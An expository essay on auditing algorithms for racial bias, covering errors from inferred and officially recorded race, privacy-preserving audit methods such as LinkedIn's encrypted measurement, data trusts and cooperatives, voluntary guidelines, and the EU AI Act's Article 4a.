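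Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found an error in the other direction. They matched about 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the average car insurance premium for their zip code, age group and sex, and inferred race with a version of BISG that adds first names. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters when grouped by self-reported race, and $3.42 higher when grouped by inferred race. Mixing the groups together would alone have cut the gap to $1.71, but the remaining errors followed zip codes closely enough to more than reverse that reduction.

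The study's design made this result likely, because premiums in the dataset vary only by zip code, age and sex. A Black voter whom the method labels white because they live in a mostly white neighbourhood therefore faces the same premium as white neighbours of the same age and sex. This case is close to the last row of the table above. The study shows inferred race can exaggerate a real gap, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens when a company assesses people individually. For Hispanic and Asian voters, inferred race slightly understated the gap.

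Under realistic assumptions, a larger sample does not make the estimated gap converge on the true one, whether the method is weighting or assigning people to a race when their probability of belonging to it is above a set threshold, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025).

### When officials assign the label

Labels from human observers can distort an audit too, especially when the observers are the people being audited. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, studied child protection in Michigan, where investigators record a child's race and recommend whether to place the child in foster care. They linked 220,832 investigations from 2008 to 2017 to school records where families had stated the child's race. Investigators had recorded a different race for about 9%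 of the white children and 11% of the Black children, usually "multiracial" or "other". Researchers often drop children with those labels from comparisons of Black and white children, and so miss any unequal treatment of them.

Baron and colleagues estimated how much disparity misclassification hides by using a rota that assigned cases to investigators almost at random. This let them compare Black and white children who faced the same prospect of further maltreatment at home, which they judged by whether a new investigation would follow within six months. Among children who did face further maltreatment, investigators placed Black children in foster care more often than white children by an estimated 8.3 percentage points. The gap measured with the investigators' own labels was 6.2 points, and misclassification hid 2.0 points, or about 24% of the disparity.

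The 24% figure is rough, because the standard error on the total is 3.7 points and the true disparity could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points. There is also little sign that investigators relabelled children to conceal discrimination, since the misclassified Black children appeared to be at slightly lower risk than the others. Baron and colleagues treat the family's answer as a second measure of race, without assuming that it is the true one. Their result fits Andrus and Villeneuve's argument that an audit's findings depend on which dimension of race an organisation records.

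### The case for imperfect inference

Some researchers and advocates want companies to infer race despite these errors, because the alternative is often no test at all. *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) examined the issue using data from Uber users who had stated their race and agreed to share it for research. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) reports that methods of inferring race significantly underestimated disparities among Uber users in some cases and significantly overestimated them in others.

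An audit often needs to establish first whether a gap exists and whom it disadvantages, which does not always require knowing the gap's exact size. In North Carolina, inferred race was accurate enough to establish both. McCartan and colleagues' conventional estimate of the party gap was 24 points, which is less than half the actual gap but still large. In the insurance data, every minority group had higher premiums than white voters, whether race was inferred or self-reported. Neither study shows that inferred race would give the right direction for a gap close to zero.

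Inferred race is therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for proving a violation or calculating compensation. American regulators have also used it to prove violations and calculate compensation. In 2013 they relied on inferred race in a case where they ordered Ally Bank to pay borrowers $80 million over discriminatory car loan pricing. Critics questioned whether such estimates could support penalties that large. Xin and colleagues recommend treating tests based on inferred race as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination.

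The evidence supports Andrus and Villeneuve's warning that inferred labels bring new bias into an audit, but it doesn't justify giving up on inference. A company could ask a sample of people for their race and use the answers to check how much its inferred labels distort the results. It would then need self-reported data from far fewer people than if it asked everyone.

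## Whether encryption, collective governance or law can contain the risks

Even a company that infers most people's race has to ask some of them and protect their answers. Andrus and Villeneuve consider privacy technology and collective control of the data as ways to make this safer. The European Union has since added a legal route.

### Hiding individuals in the data

A file has k-anonymity if each combination of identifying details in it belongs to at least k people. To achieve this, an analyst removes details or makes them coarser. In the staff file described earlier, a colleague could find the salary of the only Samoan employee in Leeds. If the file listed only "northern England" and "Asian or Pacific Islander", five people might match, and the colleague could not tell which row was the right one. But the analyst could no longer check how the company treats Samoan staff.

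If all five matching people earned the same salary, the colleague would still learn it. P-sensitivity prevents this by requiring at least p different values of the sensitive detail within each matching group. Andrus and Villeneuve describe it as altering people's answers so that nobody can be certain of any one person's answer. Altering answers is one way to meet the requirement, but an analyst can also merge groups.

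Differential privacy adds calibrated randomness, so that a result reveals almost nothing about any one person. Andrus and Villeneuve write that removing one person would leave the result unchanged, which is slightly too strong. The standard definition limits how much one person can change the probability of any result:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it), and the same with the two sides swapped

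A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy but adds more randomness, which makes small samples less useful. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which fairness measures were reliable for a sample of 1,000 people at an ε of about 0.5. At an ε of 0.05, they were reliable only for samples of more than 5,000.

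Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose a hiring company wants to count applicants from group B, and an applicant's record is 1 if they belong to the group and 0 if they don't. A trusted outside body takes an applicant's 1 and picks a random number, 7. It adds 7 to get 8 and subtracts 7 to get −6, then keeps the 8 and gives the company the −6. Neither share reveals the answer, but their average is 1. The same works for totals:

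| | In group B? | Random number | Outside body's share | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | −6 |
| Applicant 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Applicant 3 | 1 | −4 | −3 | 5 |
| Total | 2 | | 8 | −4 |

The two parties exchange only their totals, whose average is 2, the number of applicants in group B. Real systems draw the random numbers from a much larger range. Multiparty computation adds no error to the result, and the Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure pay gaps by gender and race. The method still requires some trust. In the version He and colleagues describe, the outside body creates the shares, so it handles each raw answer first and has to delete it afterwards.

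Andrus and Villeneuve accept that encryption and similar techniques protect people from discrimination by anyone who would otherwise see their data, and from some misuse and surveillance. But the techniques only address whether someone can trace data to a person. They give people no say in what an organisation records about them or how it uses the records, and they do not add categories that a form leaves out.

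### LinkedIn's encrypted audits

In 2022, Andrus and Villeneuve could fairly call private fairness audits experimental, but LinkedIn now runs them on its working systems. Osoba, He and colleagues, who built the method at LinkedIn, explain this in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026).

About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. The team first tried to correct statistically for the differences between these members and everyone else. This gave the right direction of bias but not the right size, so they estimate members' race with BISG and combine the estimates with the survey answers.

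Before an audit, the software randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers to another of six racial categories. This corresponds to an ε of 4.5, which Osoba and colleagues concede is weak protection on its own. Even this much randomness can distort the data on a small group. If 10 of 1,000 respondents were Native American, nine or ten would keep that label and about ten others would get it by chance, so roughly half of the people with the label would be mislabeled. An analyst who knows the rate of random changes can correct for them on average, but the estimate for the group will be less precise.

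Two teams then carry out the audit. The responsible AI team holds the race probabilities, and the product team holds the results of the system being tested.

1. Both teams encrypt every member ID in both files, each with its own key. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a member ends up with the same scrambled ID in each file.
2. The product team shuffles the race file before returning it, so the responsible AI team cannot use the order of the rows to identify anyone.
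3. The responsible AI team matches the two files by scrambled ID and then deletes the IDs.
4. It uses the race probabilities to compute weighted totals of the product team's results, which stay encrypted. The encryption allows addition without unlocking the individual numbers.
5. The product team decrypts only the figures for each group.

Neither team sees a member's identity, race estimate and result together. In a test on artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003.

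Osoba and colleagues report audits of two systems. For a system that ranks members, they found no significant sign in the top six positions that it placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken as one group, below less relevant members. For a system that recommends items, they found no significant difference in recommendation quality across six racial groups. LinkedIn classed both systems as low in bias.

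These results are weaker than they appear. LinkedIn weights members by their BISG probabilities, which tends to understate gaps. The margins of error account for sample size but not for mistakes in the race estimates. LinkedIn also counts a gap as significant only if the groups' margins of error do not overlap, a rule that can miss statistically significant differences. Combining three groups into one could hide a problem that affects only one of them.

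The audits also left out members outside the United States and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws. In the recommendation audit, every racial group scored below 80% of the average for the system's full test data, so the audited members were not typical. Osoba and colleagues think the exclusions are the most likely cause. The audits are good evidence that encrypted measurement works at scale, but only modest evidence that LinkedIn's systems are fair.

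Other organisations may find the method hard to copy, because testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by a single party. Both teams also work for LinkedIn, which chooses what to measure, so the encryption does not limit the company's control. It also does not fully protect members from a government demand for their data. The software deletes its working data after each audit, but LinkedIn has to keep the survey answers because every audit starts from them.

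Airbnb and Meta both use outside partners in their audits. Osoba and colleagues describe how Airbnb measures gaps in how often guests of different races get their bookings accepted. An outside partner helps with the computation, and Airbnb protects the data with k-anonymity and p-sensitivity. Meta uses BISG and outside facilitators to check who sees its advertisements, and adds randomness to the group totals instead of to individual answers. An outside partner makes it harder for a company to link a user to a race, but it gives users a say in the audit only if the company agrees to share decisions about the audit with them.

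### What people say they would share

A secure audit still needs people to take part. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries and analysed 795 of the responses. After an explanation of multiparty computation, participants chose five times between two schemes for checking hiring software, with the option to reject both. The schemes varied in seven features. Participants then ranked the features directly. The weights below are shares of 100% across all seven:

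| Feature | Weight in the direct ranking | Weight in the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Method of protecting the data | 19.1% | 15.1% |
| Type of information requested | 17.6% | 10.8% |
| Fairness goal | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Payment | 7.8% | 23.6% |

People said that privacy mattered most and money least, but payment had the largest influence on their choices. Storage location came second, at 20.3%. These choices may understate how much people cared about privacy, because every scheme already included anonymisation and encryption, and the privacy protections differed only in whether the data was also split between parties. If some schemes had offered no protection, privacy might have influenced their choices much more.

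Participants also rated each option separately, on a scale that He and colleagues converted to 0–100, and broader requests scored higher. A request for demographic data alone scored 67, while one that also asked for hiring decisions and qualifications scored 75. People were also happier for a company to use their data to develop and test its software (79) than only to test it (72). He and colleagues suggest that participants thought richer data would do more for fairness. This is plausible, since a company cannot learn much from applicants' ethnicities without knowing who was hired, but the survey did not test the explanation.

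Non-white participants rated basic anonymisation and encryption at 80, compared with 74 among white participants. This is some evidence against the fear that the people most exposed to discrimination will be the least willing to help measure it. But they were paid survey participants judging imaginary schemes, and a score of 80 does not mean that 80% of people would hand over their data. Actual participation can be much lower, as on LinkedIn, where 6% of members have stated their race.

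Participants would trust research centres more than specialised commercial companies to store the data, rating them 77 and 57 respectively. They also preferred auditors and regulators (74) to the companies that develop hiring software (64) for running the scheme.

### Data trusts and cooperatives

Andrus and Villeneuve want to give the people in the data more power than a choice of where to store it. In a data cooperative, people pool their data and govern its use together. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages the pooled data for the people it describes. Either body could hold applicants' race and run an encrypted comparison with an employer's decisions, so Andrus and Villeneuve see collective governance as an addition to privacy technology. They assess the two remedies roughly as follows:

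| Risk | Privacy technology | Trust or cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Hides who gave which answer | Gives members more control over who knows what |
| Wrong or ill-fitting personal label | No help | Lets members help choose categories and raise objections |
| Misuse | Some protection | Sets clear limits on use |
| Surveillance | Some protection | Reduces the risk but does not remove it |
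| Categories that misrepresent a group | No help | Lets the group define itself |
| Company control | No help | Gives members influence over what counts as fair |

Andrus and Villeneuve's best example of collective governance is Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. Some tribes that led their own data collection rejected "blood quantum", an ancestry-based standard for membership imposed by outsiders, and used their own definitions. This shows that a community can replace categories that misrepresent it. It is weaker evidence that a community can get an employer to open its hiring system to inspection, and Andrus and Villeneuve name no trust or cooperative that has supported a fairness audit.

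Andrus and Villeneuve concede that if a trust or cooperative rewards people for contributing, those who are already poor or exploited may give up the most privacy. The survey by He and colleagues makes this worry more credible, because participants rated a scheme with no payment at 40 and one with a $5 gift card at 80. But the survey results were not reported by income, so it is unclear whether poorer people responded more strongly.

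Data from a cooperative's members can also expose people who never joined. A company could use it to make inferences about similar people, much as US immigration authorities did with phone location data. Andrus and Villeneuve say that trustees and cooperatives should watch for such effects and reduce them where they can, but this leaves non-members dependent on a body in which they have no vote.

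A small membership would also limit what an audit could find. Suppose only 40 of the 400 applicants from group B in the hiring example belonged to a cooperative. Even if they were typical of the group, the margin of error on their invitation rate would be about 12 percentage points either way, larger than the 10-point gap between the two groups. The members would also need someone who understood fairness measures well enough to question the company's choice.

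The hardest problem for collective governance is that companies have little reason to cooperate. Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that trusts or cooperatives will form to govern demographic data unless someone compels companies to handle it responsibly, or to deal with discrimination at all. They want employees to argue for these arrangements inside their companies while academics, activists and policymakers press for stronger enforcement. Of their remedies, only collective governance addresses all six risks, but it has the least evidence behind it.

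### Voluntary guidelines

Villeneuve's next attempt, with McCullough, was more modest. *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* advises organisations that run fairness audits. They wrote it with help from a working group that met monthly from January 2023 to March 2024. They keep the six risks and add a seventh, that companies may extract knowledge from Indigenous and other historically dispossessed communities. They also ask organisations to let people describe themselves, define fairness with them, seek consent throughout, and focus on the groups most at risk.

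The guidelines cover every stage of a project, from planning to destroying the data, and separate minimum requirements from recommended practices. The minimum includes opt-in consent, a public account of the results and prompt deletion. Most of the measures that would transfer power to affected communities are only recommended. A team can meet the minimum for planning by learning about these communities from published research and intermediaries, without involving them directly. The guidelines also recommend, but do not require, giving people a way to challenge a system's existence and halting a system whose bias the team cannot fix.

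McCullough and Villeneuve also leave out data trusts and cooperatives, and they accept that a fairness audit may justify more risk than other uses of demographic data. They would allow inference only as a last resort and after consulting community advocates or equity experts, but they acknowledge that some audits, such as LinkedIn's, would be impossible without it. These changes make the advice easier for companies to adopt, but companies remain in charge and face no consequences for ignoring it.

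### What EU law now permits

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act already let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, process special category data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. Providers are the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market. Special category data are the kinds of personal data that EU law protects most strictly, such as ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation.

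The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and moved this permission to a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The preamble gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of public services. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The amendment delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, but lawmakers wanted providers to be able to start checking for bias before those duties apply.

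An organisation may rely on Article 4a only if the processing is strictly necessary. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the other main safeguards. The organisation must be unable to do the task adequately with artificial or anonymised data, and it must put technical limits on re-use, apply state-of-the-art security and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's general data protection law still applies outside these exceptions.

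In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to limit any wider permission to strictly necessary cases, define its scope clearly and attach robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. Lawmakers kept the strict necessity test. But almost anyone who develops or uses AI can rely on Article 4a, so the protection depends heavily on how strictly regulators interpret "necessary".

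Article 4a also departs from the continuing consent that Andrus and Villeneuve propose. The EU treats the detection of bias as a substantial public interest, a legal ground separate from consent. There is a good argument for this in hiring, because applicants who depend on an employer's goodwill may be unable to refuse freely. A public-interest ground also lets an audit go ahead even if too few people would consent. But an organisation may then be able to analyse someone's ethnicity without their agreement. The organisation also still has to request or infer the data.

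The safeguards in Article 4a mainly address privacy and misuse. Deletion also helps a little with surveillance, since a government cannot demand records that no longer exist. The safeguards do not ensure that people are labelled correctly or that the categories suit the groups they describe, and they leave the organisation to decide what counts as fair. Article 4a removes a legal obstacle to audits but does not require anyone to run one. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, which creates some of the outside pressure that Andrus and Villeneuve thought companies would need. Article 4a gives the other organisations it covers no reason to run an audit.
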